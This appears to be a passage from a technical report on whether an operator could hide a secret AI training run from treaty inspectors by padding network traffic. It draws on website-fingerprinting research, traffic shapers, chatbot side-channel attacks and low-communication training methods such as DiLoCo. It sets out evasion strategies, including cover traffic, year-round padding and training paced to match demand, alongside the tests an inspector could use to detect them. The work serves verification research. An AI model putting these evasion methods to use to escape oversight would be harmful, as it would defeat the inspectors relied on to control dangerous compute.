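The success rate for Tor comes from a particular attack, so an ideal attacker might do better. Random guessing among 800 sites would succeed 0.125 percent of the time. Tamaraw's stronger settings come close to that, but they send almost eight times as much data as the unprotected pages. The minimum amount of data is much lower, partly because it assumes a defender who knows every page's size in advance and has to hide only the total size.

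The proof also shows why padding is harder to use in a data center. The web schemes add dummy data to small pages so that large pages do not stand out. An operator who trains in secret cannot make honest operators pad their traffic to match. It can blend in only with services that already send at least as much data over the monitored link, or whose operators pad for their own reasons.

### Cover traffic in anonymity networks

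Padding a connection hides what passes along it, but an observer can still see who is communicating. Mix networks try to hide that too by passing messages through a chain of servers. Each server delays and reorders messages so that an observer cannot match what goes in with what comes out. Reordering achieves nothing if only one person is using the network, so the software also sends dummy messages.

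In Loopix, a 2017 design, each user's software sends messages at random times but at a fixed average rate. If the user has written something, the next message carries it; otherwise, the software sends a dummy. The software also sends messages that travel through the network and return to their sender. The servers delay each message by a random amount. An observer can't tell a busy user from an idle one, as long as the busy user doesn't write faster than the software sends.

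This protection adds a lot of traffic for users who send few messages. If the software sends two messages per second on average and the user writes one every ten seconds, nineteen of every twenty messages are dummies, an overhead of 1,900 percent.

The Nym network uses the Loopix design for web browsing. *Website fingerprinting on Nym* (Jollès, Wicky and colleagues, 2026) reports that Nym's traffic still leaks features that help an observer identify web pages, despite the delays and cover traffic. The paper also presents an additional defense that inserts imitation bursts. According to a summary by Lantern, this defense cuts an attack's F1 score, which combines missed and false identifications, from 0.87 to 0.39. The summary gives overheads of 4.22 times for bandwidth and 3.78 times for delay.

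A network can provide at most two of strong anonymity, low bandwidth overhead and low delay, a limit researchers call the anonymity trilemma. It arises because other messages can hide a message only if they are in the network at the same time. Suppose 1,000 people each send one message every 100 seconds, so ten messages enter the network per second. A message that waits one second mixes with about ten others. To mix with about 1,000, it would have to wait 100 seconds, or everyone would have to send 100 times as many messages.

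Pulls and colleagues see a close parallel to the trilemma in website fingerprinting, where an effective defense also seems to need both extra data and extra delay. The parallel with a data center is looser, because the trilemma concerns hiding one person among many, while the operator wants to hide what kind of work a whole building is doing. Still, cover traffic that imitates a chat service has to keep delays within what users would accept, so the operator would mostly have to use extra bandwidth.

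### Shapers built for servers

Some newer systems protect servers instead of individual users. *Pacer*, by Mehta, Alzayat and colleagues, addresses the risk that one cloud customer could infer what another is sending by watching for congestion on a shared link. Pacer sorts a service's pages or videos into groups and sends everything in a group on the same schedule, padded to at least the length of the longest item, so the schedule cannot depend on which of those items the user requested. A separate software layer below the customer's own system controls when packets are sent, so that a heavy computation does not slightly delay them.

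For a medical website with 6,879 pages in three groups, padding overhead averaged 142.8 percent. At its limit, the server handled 14.4 percent fewer requests per second, and answers took 10 to 18 times as long. For a video service with 19 groups, padding added an average of four times the original data. Each video segment took 30 to 400 milliseconds to arrive instead of less than one millisecond, but viewers would not have noticed because players load segments in advance. Pacer needed two dedicated processor cores, which could shape about 7.7 Gb/s of traffic.

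Mehta and colleagues also tested simpler rounding rules on the medical pages. Rounding sizes up to a multiple of 100 added only 0.1 percent to the data sent, but left 219 pages with a size that no other page shared. Rounding up to a power of two added 51 percent and still left one page with a unique size. Rounding that adds little data therefore protects typical pages but leaves unusual ones identifiable by their size.

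*NetShaper* (Sabzi, Vora and colleagues, 2023) describes a system that does not use fixed groups. At regular intervals, the system measures how many bytes are waiting, adds random noise to that number, and sends that much data, using dummy bytes if necessary. The noise provides differential privacy, a mathematical limit on what an observer can learn. For two similar streams, the probability of any particular set of observations under one is at most e^*a* times its probability under the other, plus a small allowance for failure. With *a* = 0.1, the two probabilities differ by at most about 11 percent, apart from that allowance. A smaller *a* gives more protection but requires more noise. Sabzi and colleagues describe the costs as modest because even a little noise defeated the best current attacks in their tests.

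This guarantee applies to each interval and weakens as the stream gets longer. That is a minor problem for a five-minute video but a serious one for a training run that lasts weeks.

Shaping can also run inside network switches, which are fast enough for large facilities. In *Defending against Traffic Analysis Attacks with Flexible In-Network Obfuscation*, Xie, Li and colleagues (2026) calculated that one such system, Ditto, added 149 to 346 percent overhead to recorded visits to Facebook, GitHub and Google. The traffic also took about two seconds longer on a 100-megabit home connection. Their own system, Securitas, splits some packets and inserts a few dummies where a trained model predicts that this will mislead a classifier. They report that it has about one forty-third of the bandwidth overhead of earlier defenses and delays each page by 0.15 seconds. Securitas saves bandwidth by changing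 only part of the traffic, so it can't hide a large difference in volume.

Pacer and NetShaper both hide which item a user requested from a known service. Both papers explicitly exclude hiding which service is running, and NetShaper also excludes hiding the type of traffic. An operator disguising training would need to hide both, so the measured overheads give only a rough idea of the overhead of such a disguise.

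### The price of external cover for the reference unit

For a training cluster disguised as one that serves users, the absolute amount of dummy traffic is more informative than the percentage bandwidth overhead. The cluster's real external traffic may be close to zero, so even a little dummy data would produce an enormous percentage. To look fully occupied, the reference unit would have to send about 0.77 Gb/s of imitation answers and receive about 0.014 Gb/s of imitation prompts.

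An ordinary network card can carry this, and two processor cores running something like Pacer could shape about ten times as much traffic. Over 30 days, the answers would total about 249 TB. Even at an assumed five cents per gigabyte, sending them would cost about $12,400, roughly what the unit could earn in three hours by serving customers. A facility with 200,000 chips would need around 600 Gb/s, but it would need the same connections to serve real customers.

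Filling the external link therefore takes little computation if the inspector measures only the size and timing of packets. It takes much more if the inspector can select recorded requests at random, obtain the keys, and rerun the requests on the declared model, because random bytes would immediately fail this check. The operator would need all 32 servers to process the matching prompts and produce 385,000 genuine tokens per second, which would leave none for training.

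The operator could serve genuine answers on half the servers and send meaningless data for the rest. Half the records would be false, and seven random checks would have a 99 percent chance of finding at least one. The operator can lower this risk only by training on fewer servers.

Reusing old answers would take less computation than generating new ones. The unit outputs about 8.3 TB a day, which would fit on the drives of a single server, and answers that the declared model really produced would pass the check. But the inspector could search for repeats, as with a replayed trace, and the operator would also have to supply matching prompts, plausible customer accounts, and server logs showing when each answer was generated.

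## What padding leaves visible: volume, duration and timing

Low-overhead cover traffic is useful to an operator only if it hides the features an inspector would look at. Most padding changes individual packets but has much less effect on total bytes, transmission duration, or how traffic rises and falls. Researchers have repeatedly identified padded web traffic from these features alone.

### Identifying websites from totals

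*Peek-a-Boo, I Still See You* (Dyer, Coull and colleagues, 2012) was the first broad comparison of padding methods. It tested whether padding could stop an eavesdropper from telling which page someone had visited through an encrypted tunnel. The researchers used recordings from two earlier studies, one of 2,000 pages and one of 775. For each trial, they picked between 2 and 775 pages at random and took 20 recordings of each. They trained a classifier on 16 recordings of each page and tested whether it could identify the other 4. This was a closed-world test, meaning the classifier had been trained on every page it might see.

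The researchers simulated nine countermeasures. Two added at most 248 bytes of random padding, choosing the amount either for each packet or once per session. Five others padded packets to a multiple of 128 bytes, to a power of two, to either 128 or 1,500 bytes, always to 1,500 bytes, or by a random amount up to that limit. The last two, traffic morphing and a simpler related method, imitated the packet sizes of another page. The classifier was trained on recordings with the same padding as the test recordings.

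They tested seven classifiers. The table shows each one's accuracy on the 775-page collection, against whichever countermeasure worked best. A burst is an unbroken run of packets in one direction.

| Features the classifier used | 2 pages | 128 pages | 775 pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Packet lengths, as relative frequencies | 71% | 3% | 0% |
| Packet lengths, as raw counts | 85% | 25% | 8% |
| Packet lengths, order and total bytes | 99% | 82% | 63% |
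| Total time | 82% | 9% | 3% |
| Total bytes in each direction | 98% | 41% | 18% |
| Bytes in each burst | 99% | 69% | 54% |
| Total time, total bytes and bursts | 99% | 80% | 61% |
| Random guessing | 50% | 0.8% | 0.1% |

The countermeasures hid packet lengths, as their designers intended, so the two classifiers that used only those lengths did badly on large sets of pages. But a classifier that ignored individual packets and used only time, bytes and bursts did almost as well as the best one.

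Without any countermeasure, a classifier using only total bytes picked the right page out of 128 about 80 percent of the time. Padding every packet to 1,500 bytes reduced this only to 63 percent. Dyer and colleagues explain that such padding changes the last few digits of the total, while the differences between pages are much larger. Total time hardly changed. Heavier padding did not reliably protect better. Padding to 1,500 bytes added 58 percent to the data, and padding by one random amount per session added 7 percent, yet the best earlier classifier was about 90 percent accurate against both.

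The researchers then tested BuFLO, their constant-rate scheme, which completely hides packet sizes and the gaps between packets. In the configuration with the lowest overhead, 94 percent, and no minimum duration, a classifier choosing among 128 pages was still right 27 percent of the time. Because BuFLO sent everything at one slow rate, larger pages took longer to send, and the accuracy of the time-only classifier rose from about 10 percent to 27 percent. Accuracy fell to 5 percent only when BuFLO sent at a higher rate for at least ten seconds, with an overhead of 419 percent.

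These tests made the eavesdropper's job easier by loading one page at a time, with nothing cached from earlier visits. But they also helped the defense, because the simulated BuFLO kept perfect time, which real software would struggle to do.

### The contest since then

Later designers looked for defenses with less overhead, but many of their results did not hold against better attacks. WTF-PAD had reduced the accuracy of the best attack of 2015 to about 20 percent. In *Deep Fingerprinting*, Sirinam and Juarez (2018) trained a neural network using only the direction of each packet. It recognized 95 sites with 98 percent accuracy on undefended traffic and more than 90 percent on traffic defended by WTF-PAD.

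The padding still had some effect in a harder, open-world test, where users also visited 20,000 sites that the attacker was not looking for. WTF-PAD reduced precision (the share of the attacker's identifications that are right) only from 99 to 96 percent, but it reduced recall (the share of relevant visits that the attacker finds) from 94 to 68 percent.

The next major attack used data much like a byte counter's readings. Shen, Ji and colleagues (2023), in *Subverting Website Fingerprinting Defenses with Robust Traffic Representation*, divided the first 80 seconds of each visit into 44-millisecond slots and counted the packets going each way in every slot. Tor's cells are all the same size, so these counts are in effect byte counts. The researchers chose packet counts after measuring how much various features reveal about a site. The number of packets per second revealed almost as much under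 WTF-PAD or FRONT as without padding.

Their attack, Robust Fingerprinting, was 96.6 percent accurate against WTF-PAD, 93.3 percent against FRONT and 93.9 percent against Walkie-Talkie, a scheme that makes pairs of sites look alike. The 2018 attack was only 49.7 percent accurate against Walkie-Talkie. Shen and colleagues then tried to defeat their own attack by padding the number of packets in each time window to a power of two. This added 45 percent more data, but the attack was still 98.6 percent accurate. A more elaborate countermeasure, which also delayed real packets, reduced accuracy to 52.6 percent and added 73 percent more data and 14 percent more time.

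Some of the dispute was about whether defenses had been tested fairly. Mathews, Holland and colleagues re-evaluated nine defenses in *SoK* that were said to offer good protection with low overhead. Without a defense, the best attack identified 95 sites with 95.1 percent accuracy.

| Defense | Method | Bandwidth overhead | Accuracy, closed world | Recall, open world |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DFD | Lengthens each burst by a random percentage | 54% | 94.2% | 92% |
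| BANP | Adds noise designed to fool neural networks | 20% | 89.6% | 99% |
| FRONT | Adds dummies near the start | 48% | 81.8% | 71% |
| BiMorphing | Imitates another site's bursts | 61% | 81.0% | 93% |
| Spring | Adds dummies by evolved rules | 93% | 80.0% | 93% |
| Interspace | Refines Spring by hand | 98% | 76.1% | 69% |
| HyWF | Splits traffic over two internet connections | 0% | 56.8% | 17% |
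| DynaFlow | Sends at a fixed rate, adjusted at intervals | 141% | 38.3% | 4% |
| TrafficSliver | Splits traffic over five Tor routes | 0% | 5.4% | 1% |

(Precision in the open-world test was 96 to 99 percent, except for TrafficSliver, where it was only 50 percent. BANP also made visits take about five times as long.)

DFD's designers had reported that no attack was more than 15 percent accurate, but they had trained the attacker on bursts lengthened by one fixed percentage and tested it on bursts lengthened by varying ones. When Mathews and colleagues trained the attacker on the defense as users would run it, accuracy rose to 94 percent. They argue that an attacker can generally adapt after the defense is fixed and generate unlimited padded examples to train on. An inspector facing a secret padding scheme would not be able to generate those examples.

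Some defenses have worked well. DynaFlow's fixed pattern left only two features to exploit, the changing send rate and the length of the visit. An attack designed for those features raised accuracy from 18 to 38 percent, but still found almost nothing in the open-world test. Tamaraw, a constant-rate scheme, held every attack that Shen and colleagues tried below 10 percent accuracy, and Cai and colleagues calculated a limit for it that applies even to an ideal attacker. Strict control of the sending rate therefore has a good record, though it adds a lot of overhead. Adding dummy traffic alone has usually done poorly, as Pulls and colleagues also found.

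The two splitting schemes add no dummy data. They work only when the observer sees just one of the routes, which in a data center would mean that a parallel cable has no tap. Tor has a splitting feature, Conflux, which its developers built for speed. Shadbeh, Khajavi and Wang (2026), in *Reality Check for Tor Website Fingerprinting in the Open World*, tested what an observer at a relay on one of two routes could learn. The 2018 attack detected 29 percent of the relevant visits, compared with 92 percent in an earlier dataset without splitting. Total volume is therefore good evidence only if the inspector's taps cover every parallel link, or sample the links well enough to estimate the total reliably.

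Shadbeh and colleagues also tested whether laboratory results hold for real traffic, which had long been doubted. They ran a Tor relay, recorded anonymous traffic from real users, and mixed in their own visits to 103 pages. They trained the 2018 attack on visits from Australia and tested it on visits from Canada. It had a precision of 95.6 percent and a recall of 92.2 percent, assuming ten irrelevant visits for every relevant one. This traffic had no padding defense, so the result confirms that the basic attack works but does not show that padding would fail in the same conditions.

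Robust Fingerprinting did worse in that test. It found 3 percent of visits when the training and test connections were in different countries, and 97 percent when the training data included both. In a separate test, random delays of up to 20 milliseconds between packets cut its recall from 98 to 31 percent. Every attack also became less accurate as the pages changed. After six months, the 2018 attack's recall had dropped from 95 to 58 percent. An inspector who learns the fine timing patterns of traffic at one facility should therefore not expect those patterns to carry over to another, or to last. Daily and monthly totals are more robust, since delays of milliseconds hardly affect them.

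### Encrypted chatbot replies

Web pages differ greatly from AI serving, but researchers have also tested chatbots. Encryption hides the text of a streamed reply but not the size and timing of each piece. In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) tested whether an eavesdropper could use these to tell what a user was asking about. They wrote 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal and sent each version 100 times to 28 commercial models, along with 11,716 unrelated questions. They then trained classifiers on the sizes of the encrypted pieces and the time between them, and tested the classifiers on wordings they had not seen.

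For 17 of the 28 models, the classifiers scored above 98 percent on a measure that combines precision and recall. The researchers projected that if there were 10,000 unrelated conversations for each one about money laundering, an eavesdropper could find 5 to 20 percent of those about money laundering with no false alarms for 17 models.

McDonald and Bar Or tested random padding, sending tokens in batches, and inserting extra packets, all of which weakened the attack without stopping it. They worked with providers, some of which have introduced initial countermeasures. The attack scored 82 to 84 percent against Google's Gemini models and 71 to 78 percent against Amazon's Nova models, still better than chance. The researchers suggest that more aggressive token batching by these services may explain the scores.

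Related attacks use coarser features. McDonald and Bar Or describe one that estimates the number of tokens in a reply from its total duration, which can reveal, for example, the target language of a translation. In *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026) recorded 60,000 encrypted conversations with ten open models on their own server. A classifier using packet sizes, timing and bursts identified the model with 97.7 percent accuracy and the type of prompt, out of six, with 76.7 percent. They also recorded groups of AI agents working together and could identify the type of task with up to 90.7 percent accuracy. All the agents used the same small model, so the differences in traffic came from the tasks.

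A defense against a different leak shows why imitating typical behavior is not enough. When part of a prompt is already cached, the first token arrives sooner, which lets one customer guess what another has asked. *Mirage* (2026) proposes delaying suspicious fast replies until they look like cache misses. It has to delay the entire stream, because holding back only the first token while the model keeps working would disturb the gaps between later tokens. Versions with less overhead that tried to match the usual distribution of delays failed on the rare, very slow replies. *Mirage* therefore sets the delay at the 97th percentile of the delays for uncached prompts, so most of the replies it protects are slower than an average miss.

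These attacks could help an inspector detect forged replies. The traffic pattern depends on the model, so replies that don't come from the declared model may have the wrong rhythm, and an inspector who has recorded that model in operation could notice. But the attacks also give honest providers good reason to pad their replies, so padding at the edge of a facility isn't suspicious in itself. Padding also makes estimates of tokens from bytes unreliable unless the operator discloses how much it adds.

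### Cumulative bytes

In a data center, the counterpart of a page's total size is the number of bytes that cross a set of links over weeks. For ordinary training, this total follows from the method. In each synchronization, a copy of the model sends and receives about one gradient, so

total bytes = 2 × size of the gradient × number of synchronizations

With the 1.34 TB gradient of the earlier example, each synchronization moves 2.68 TB. Over 30 days, the rates calculated earlier for the reference unit of 256 GPUs add up as follows:

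| Activity | Average rate | Total in 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Streaming answers to users | 0.096 GB/s | 0.25 petabytes |
| DiLoCo, synchronizing every 500 steps | 0.54 GB/s | 1.4 petabytes |
| Moving cached context, DeepSeek-V3 | 31 GB/s | 80 petabytes |
| Training, synchronizing every 10 seconds | 268 GB/s | 695 petabytes |

Padding only adds data, so the operator cannot fake a low total, provided the taps cover all the links and the counters are accurate. If only one petabyte crossed the links between copies in a month, the copies could have synchronized that gradient at most about 370 times, while an ordinary run would need 259,200 synchronizations. A high total is weaker evidence, because cached context or dummy data could account for it.

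The operator can reduce the real data by compressing it or synchronizing less often. At four bits per weight, the same petabyte would allow almost 1,500 synchronizations, more than enough for a month of DiLoCo. A smaller model would also need less data per synchronization. Cumulative bytes can therefore rule out ordinary training of a large model, but not low-communication training.

On the web, hiding a total means padding small pages to match large ones. An operator who declares a serving facility faces the same problem from the other side, because its hidden activity is the large page. Without compression or less frequent synchronization, it has to make the facility's declared work look much larger or spread the training over more time. Suppose the declared service would plausibly move 31 GB/s between copies. If the operator replaced all of that with gradient data, a run that normally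 takes 60 days would need

60 × 268 / 31 ≈ 519 days

or about 17 months. The chips would sit idle for most of that time, unless the operator used them for real serving.

### Sustained activity and demand

A large training run lasts for weeks and then ends, while a service keeps going as long as it has customers. To hide the length of a run, an operator has to send dummy traffic before it starts or after it stops. BuFLO had the same problem with web pages that took longer to load than its ten-second minimum. To hide a 60-day run, an operator would have to keep traffic going for well over 60 days every time.

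The relationship between traffic and demand is harder still to imitate. Cui, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey of Website Fingerprinting Attacks and Defenses in Tor*, note that timing is difficult to disguise because it depends on users, network conditions and how servers respond. In a serving facility, interconnect traffic should rise and fall with the number of tokens processed. An inspector can test this by comparing the two hour by hour and fitting a straight line:

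interconnect bytes = *a* + *b* × tokens

Here *b* is the data needed per token and *a* is the traffic that remains when nobody is using the service. Steady training makes *a* large, but in an honest facility it should be small once the inspector has allowed for model loading and maintenance.

Suppose a unit moves 31 GB/s of cached context by day. If demand fell at night to 17.6 percent of its daytime level, as on the agent platform described earlier, this traffic would fall to 5.5 GB/s. A hidden training job sending a constant 20 GB/s would raise the total to 51 GB/s by day and 25.5 GB/s at night. Total traffic would then fall by only half at night, while demand fell by more than four-fifths. The fitted line would give *a* = 20 GB/s.

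The operator could correct the shape by adding dummy data during the day. To make 25.5 GB/s equal 17.6 percent of the peak, it would have to raise daytime traffic to 145 GB/s, including 94 GB/s of dummy data. The line would then pass through zero, but each token would appear to take 327 kB instead of DeepSeek-V3's 70 kB. The published figure for Qwen-2.5 72B is also 327 kB, so the inspector needs to know which model is really in use.

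Alternatively, the operator could vary the training speed with demand. If it trained at full speed for 12 hours a day and at 17.6 percent for the other 12, it would average 59 percent, and a 60-day run would take 102 days. This is slower but needs no dummy data, and it would pass the hourly test if the volume per token also looked right. Irregular events are harder to plan for. When a gateway fails or the main customers' offices close for a holiday, traffic on the interconnect should drop too, and a disguise that follows a fixed daily schedule would not reproduce that drop.

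The test has two limits. Demand for a service with customers around the world may vary little over the day, which would leave less variation to compare. An operator that invents users can also schedule their demand to match the training. The line would then fit well, and the inspector would have to find out whether the users exist.

### Padding all year round

An operator might avoid these problems by sending the same amount of data every hour of the year, whether or not it is training. Gradients would replace dummy data only while a run lasted, so an observer could not work out the run's start, length or actual volume from the totals.

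The bandwidth needed makes this impractical on the web, but it might be practical in a data center. Holding the reference unit's links at 268 GB/s for a year would send about 8.5 exabytes while using only about 1 percent of the capacity of the links between units. At the edge, imitation answers would cost about $151,000 a year per unit at the five cents per gigabyte assumed earlier, compared with $12 million for the unit's hardware and its share of the building. The price of bandwidth probably wouldn't deter the operator.

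Year-round padding hides when the facility trains, but it does so by making the facility always look as if it could be training. A facility that declares a text service and sends 695 petabytes a month between copies of its model has to explain almost all of that traffic. The operator could pad to a lower level that fits its declared service, but that level limits how fast the copies can synchronize. At 31 GB/s, the ordinary 60-day run again takes 17 months. If the operator later wants a faster run, it has to raise the level, and the inspector will see the increase.

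A government could order every data center in the country to pad its links to the same level. No site would then stand out, just as no web page stands out when a defense pads every page to the size of the largest. But the agreement doesn't require an inspector to single out one violator. The inspector could ask every facility why it needs the traffic, and none could explain it by the users it serves.

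The operator might say that it pads traffic to protect customers' privacy or its own trade secrets. This is plausible at the edge, where outsiders can observe the traffic, but less so for cables inside a guarded building, although a cautious operator might worry about insiders or the inspector. The inspector cannot tell what the data are from either the constant volume or the operator's explanation.

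## Inspecting interconnect traffic held at a constant rate

An operator that keeps traffic on its internal links at a constant rate removes the most recognizable feature of ordinary training, its rhythm. Measurements from working clusters show that this rhythm is regular and that an observer can learn a lot from it without reading any data.

### The rhythm of gradient synchronization

*SkeletonHunter* (Liu, Qian and colleagues, 2025) studied a cloud of more than 40,000 GPUs that Alibaba rents out for training. In a 15-minute recording of a typical job, each network card alternated between peaks of up to 15 Gb/s and almost no traffic. The real peaks were close to the full speed of the links, but they appear lower in the recording because the monitoring averaged traffic over a second. A training step on this cloud typically lasts about 30 seconds. According to @Scale's *Alibaba HPN*, ordinary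 cloud computing generates millions of small flows, while training sends a few very large ones from each server, at speeds such as 400 Gb/s.

The bursts are also uneven on much shorter timescales. When Luangsomboon, Fazel and colleagues trained an image classifier with only 25 million weights, some 5-millisecond intervals carried more than 60 times the average traffic (*On the Burstiness of Distributed Machine Learning Traffic*, 2024). Each active phase contained a series of bursts because the software exchanged the gradient one layer at a time, starting with the last.

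Some jobs divide a model's layers among machines that work like an assembly line. *HyGra* (2026) describes how their traffic rises as the first batches enter the line, levels off, and falls as the last ones leave, rather than simply switching on and off. This cycle also repeats. *Supercharging Packet-level Network Simulation of Large Model Training via Memoization and Fast-Forwarding* (2026) reports that skipping the stable periods could make a simulation of GPT training 120 times faster, with an average error of 1 percent in the time each transfer took.

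Alibaba cannot see its customers' models, so Liu and colleagues worked out the layout of each job from traffic alone. They recorded the traffic on every network card, converted each record into frequencies, and grouped the cards with similar patterns. Cards in the same position in different copies of a model have the same traffic pattern, so the size of a group gives the number of copies. Small differences in timing show the order of the pipeline stages. In their 512-GPU example, each GPU communicated with only nine of the 64 destinations the network's design would suggest.

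They use these layouts to find network faults with 98.2 percent precision, which suggests the layouts are mostly right. But the customers had no reason to disguise their layouts. An inspector could use the same method to check the operator's account of which machines share a copy of a model.

### The effect of a fixed rate

Constant-rate shaping would defeat this method, because every card would show the same flat line. The average rate and the total number of bytes would remain visible. The set of machines that exchange data would also remain visible unless the operator sent dummy data between machines that have no reason to communicate. In the 512-GPU example, hiding nine real destinations among 64 would increase traffic about sevenfold if all 64 had to look equally busy.

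A fixed rate also slows training if it is below the job's peak need. Luangsomboon and colleagues give a formula for the data that pile up:

largest backlog = maximum over all *t* of [*E*(*t*) − *r* × *t*]

Here *E*(*t*) is the most data the job produces in any period of length *t*, and *r* is the rate of the link. In the earlier example, a link carries 10 GB in 0.2 seconds of every five-second step, an average of 2 GB/s. If the operator holds the link at that average, 9.6 GB will still be waiting when the burst ends, and sending the whole gradient will take 5 seconds instead of 0.2. If the machines cannot continue until it arrives, each step will take 9.8 seconds, almost twice as long as before.

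| Fixed rate | Time to send 10 GB | Length of a step | Training speed | Dummy data per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 GB/s | 0.2 s | 5.0 s | 100% | 240 GB |
| 10 GB/s | 1 s | 5.8 s | 86% | 48 GB |
| 2 GB/s | 5 s | 9.8 s | 51% | 9.6 GB |
| 0.5 GB/s | 20 s | 24.8 s | 20% | 2.4 GB |

Real training software loses less time than this, because it can send the gradient of one layer while it computes the next. But synchronized training is very sensitive to delay. Liu and colleagues cite a finding that adding 10 microseconds to each round trip can slow training by about 20 percent, so traffic-shaping equipment that held packets back even briefly could slow training considerably.

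An operator with fast links could avoid most of the slowdown by choosing a high rate, but the inspector would then see a link carrying an enormous amount of data around the clock.

### Padding only adds traffic

Padding only adds traffic, so the visible total is an upper limit on the real traffic, whatever rate the operator chooses. The operator can make a quiet link look busy, but not the reverse. This favors the inspector, because ordinary training on the reference unit needs 268 GB/s between copies of the model, while serving needs almost nothing there.

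Scher and Thiergart used the same difference when they proposed groups of, for example, 128 chips with fast links inside the group and only enough outside bandwidth for text. Their proposal enforces a bandwidth limit, but an inspector who only measures traffic can use the difference just as well.

If the taps cover every link, the operator can either claim that its serving facility normally has busy links or train in a way that needs less communication.

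### Keeping every link busy

If an operator declares a policy of filling all its links at all times, the inspector should ask for an engineering reason. Network engineers smooth traffic to prevent congestion, but they do it by spacing out real packets, which requires no dummy data. Machines also send each other regular signals to confirm that they are working, but these signals are tiny.

Cankaya proposes that whatever leaves the facility should be explainable from what entered it and from the declared state of the machines. The inspector could apply the same principle to the interconnect. An operator with an honest reason for padding could generate the dummy data from a secret key and give the inspector the key afterwards. The inspector would then recompute a random sample of the padding packets and confirm that they contained only dummy data. Gradients would not match the expected sequence,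 even if the operator had encrypted them to look random. This check would require taps that record some content or its hashes, not just byte counts.

The inspector could also ask the operator to turn the padding off for a few hours, at a time the inspector chooses. Users of an honest service would notice nothing, and traffic between copies should fall almost to zero. A hidden training run would have to stop synchronizing or become visible. But the operator could suspend the run and resume it later, losing only those hours, and a run that synchronized every 83 minutes, like the DiLoCo example for the reference unit, could keep computing through a short pause in padding. The pause therefore has to be longer than any plausible gap between synchronizations. If the operator can't give a good reason for padding the links between copies, it would be simpler to agree that it won't pad them.

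### Training with less communication

Low-communication training is a stronger response because it reduces the real traffic. In DiLoCo, *M* groups of machines start from the same weights and each takes *H* ordinary training steps on its own data. Each group then calculates how far its weights have moved, and the groups average the results:

Δ = (1/*M*) × Σ [*w*(start) − *w*ᵢ(after *H* steps)]

A second optimizer uses Δ to update the shared weights, and the next round begins. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), from Google DeepMind and Google Research, notes that this method divides the total traffic by *H* but leaves the peaks as high as before. An alarm triggered by bursts can therefore still detect the training, as it did in the two-server experiment.

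*Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (2025) describes a later version that removes much of this weakness. It splits the model into fragments and synchronizes them at different times, while the chips keep computing. In a comparison with ordinary training, using a model with 1 billion weights and 250 billion tokens of text, the total data exchanged fell from 4,418 TB to 11 TB and the peak fell eightfold, with no loss of quality overall. The paper estimates that training over a 1 Gb/s link would take 8.75 hours, compared with 1,097 hours for the ordinary method. With unlimited bandwidth, either method would take 6.75 hours.

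The method is meant for training across distant data centers, not for disguise. But it produces smaller, more frequent transfers without any dummy data, so an inspector cannot rely on the height of traffic bursts to identify training.

### Limiting totals as well as peaks

The two-server experiment shows what a limit on total traffic adds. The DiLoCo run transferred about 100 GB, in bursts far above the 1 MB/s alarm. If an operator spread the same data evenly at 1 MB/s, sending it would take

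100 × 10⁹ bytes / 10⁶ bytes per second = 100,000 s ≈ 28 hours

The ordinary version of the run sent over 10 TB at about 2 GB/s, so it must have lasted at least 83 minutes. At 1 MB/s it would take almost four months, about 2,000 times as long. The DiLoCo version would take only about 20 times as long. Sarbakysh and Moskvin argue that an operator could not get around a reasonable limit by training for longer, because the limit would slow training by a prohibitive factor, such as 100. Their argument holds for the ordinary run in their experiment, but not for the DiLoCo run if the only limit is on the rate.

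The second alarm, at 2 GB per hour, would catch the smoothed traffic after 33 minutes. To stay below it, the operator would have to spread the run over at least 50 hours. A monthly limit could be much tighter. The text service in the experiment averaged 10 kB/s, or 26 GB a month. If the inspector allowed twice that, the DiLoCo run would take 58 days, about 1,000 times as long as the original.

Limits can be tighter over longer periods because bursts of legitimate traffic average out. A monthly limit only has to allow for a busy month, rather than for the busiest second as a rate limit does. At a steady 1 MB/s, a link could carry 2.6 TB in a month, fifty times the monthly allowance in this example. Sarbakysh and Moskvin also found totals more reliable for triggering alarms than momentary rates, which are noisy. But an alarm based on a long period may come late, so the inspector needs both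 kinds of limit.

### Why the experiment does not settle the frontier case

A larger model does not necessarily make the inspector's task easier, even though its gradient takes longer to send at a given rate. At 1 MB/s, sending the 1.34 TB gradient of a model with 671 billion weights would take more than 15 days for each synchronization. But large facilities need higher limits than two servers do, and the bandwidth needed for low-communication training does not have to grow with the model.

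In simulations for *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication*, the best method needed 1 to 5 Gb/s to keep the chips computing 95 percent of the time, whether the model had 1, 10 or 100 billion weights. A larger model has more data to send, but each step takes longer, which leaves more time to send it. *Eager Updates For Overlapped Communication and Computation in DiLoCo* (2025) reports that a variant could train a simulated model with 100 billion weights using 0.4 Gb/s, compared with 471.5 Gb/s for ordinary training. The 0.4 Gb/s rate is 50 times the 1 MB/s threshold, but about half of the 0.77 Gb/s that the reference unit would send to real users.

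These figures come from simulations of how long chips wait for data, which cannot show whether a very large model would learn properly. The real training runs are much smaller. The Decoupled DiLoCo team trained a model with 12 billion weights using eight groups of chips across the United States. Training ran about as fast as it did with all the chips in one data center, while ordinary training over the same distances was more than 10 to 20 times slower. The team calls this comparison somewhat contrived, because a serious project would have arranged more bandwidth. In a separate test on 1.3 trillion tokens, a model with 2 billion weights trained with Decoupled DiLoCo did as well as one trained in the ordinary way.

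Compression seems to have a limit. When the team reduced each number in the exchange from 16 bits to 4, the model's error on unseen data rose by only 0.09 percent, but it rose by 32 percent at 2 bits and 83 percent at 1 bit. Synchronization methods can still improve, however. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) estimates that with eight groups of machines and links of 200 megabits per second, a new scheme could train on 1 trillion tokens in about 16 weeks, compared with 29 for DiLoCo. If an inspector set a bandwidth limit based on DiLoCo's needs, it would restrict training less than expected.

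A more cautious approach is to base the limit on the best known method. A 60-day run on the reference unit, with ten-second steps and one synchronization every 500 steps, would synchronize about 1,040 times. At 4 bits per weight, each synchronization would send 0.34 TB in each direction, or about 350 TB over the whole run. If the inspector allowed 10 TB a month in each direction between copies, the run would take almost three years. An honest operator could still load the model about seven times a month at two bytes per weight. The limit would be weaker if a large model could learn with even fewer synchronizations, which none of these experiments can rule out. It would also be too low for services that move cached context between units, unless the operator agreed to keep each request within one unit.

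### Testing how traffic responds to load

If the operator says its service needs heavy traffic between machines, the inspector can apply the straight-line test described earlier. The line would be flat on a link held at a constant rate. A flat line would contradict a claim that users cause the traffic, though it would not by itself prove that the operator is training.

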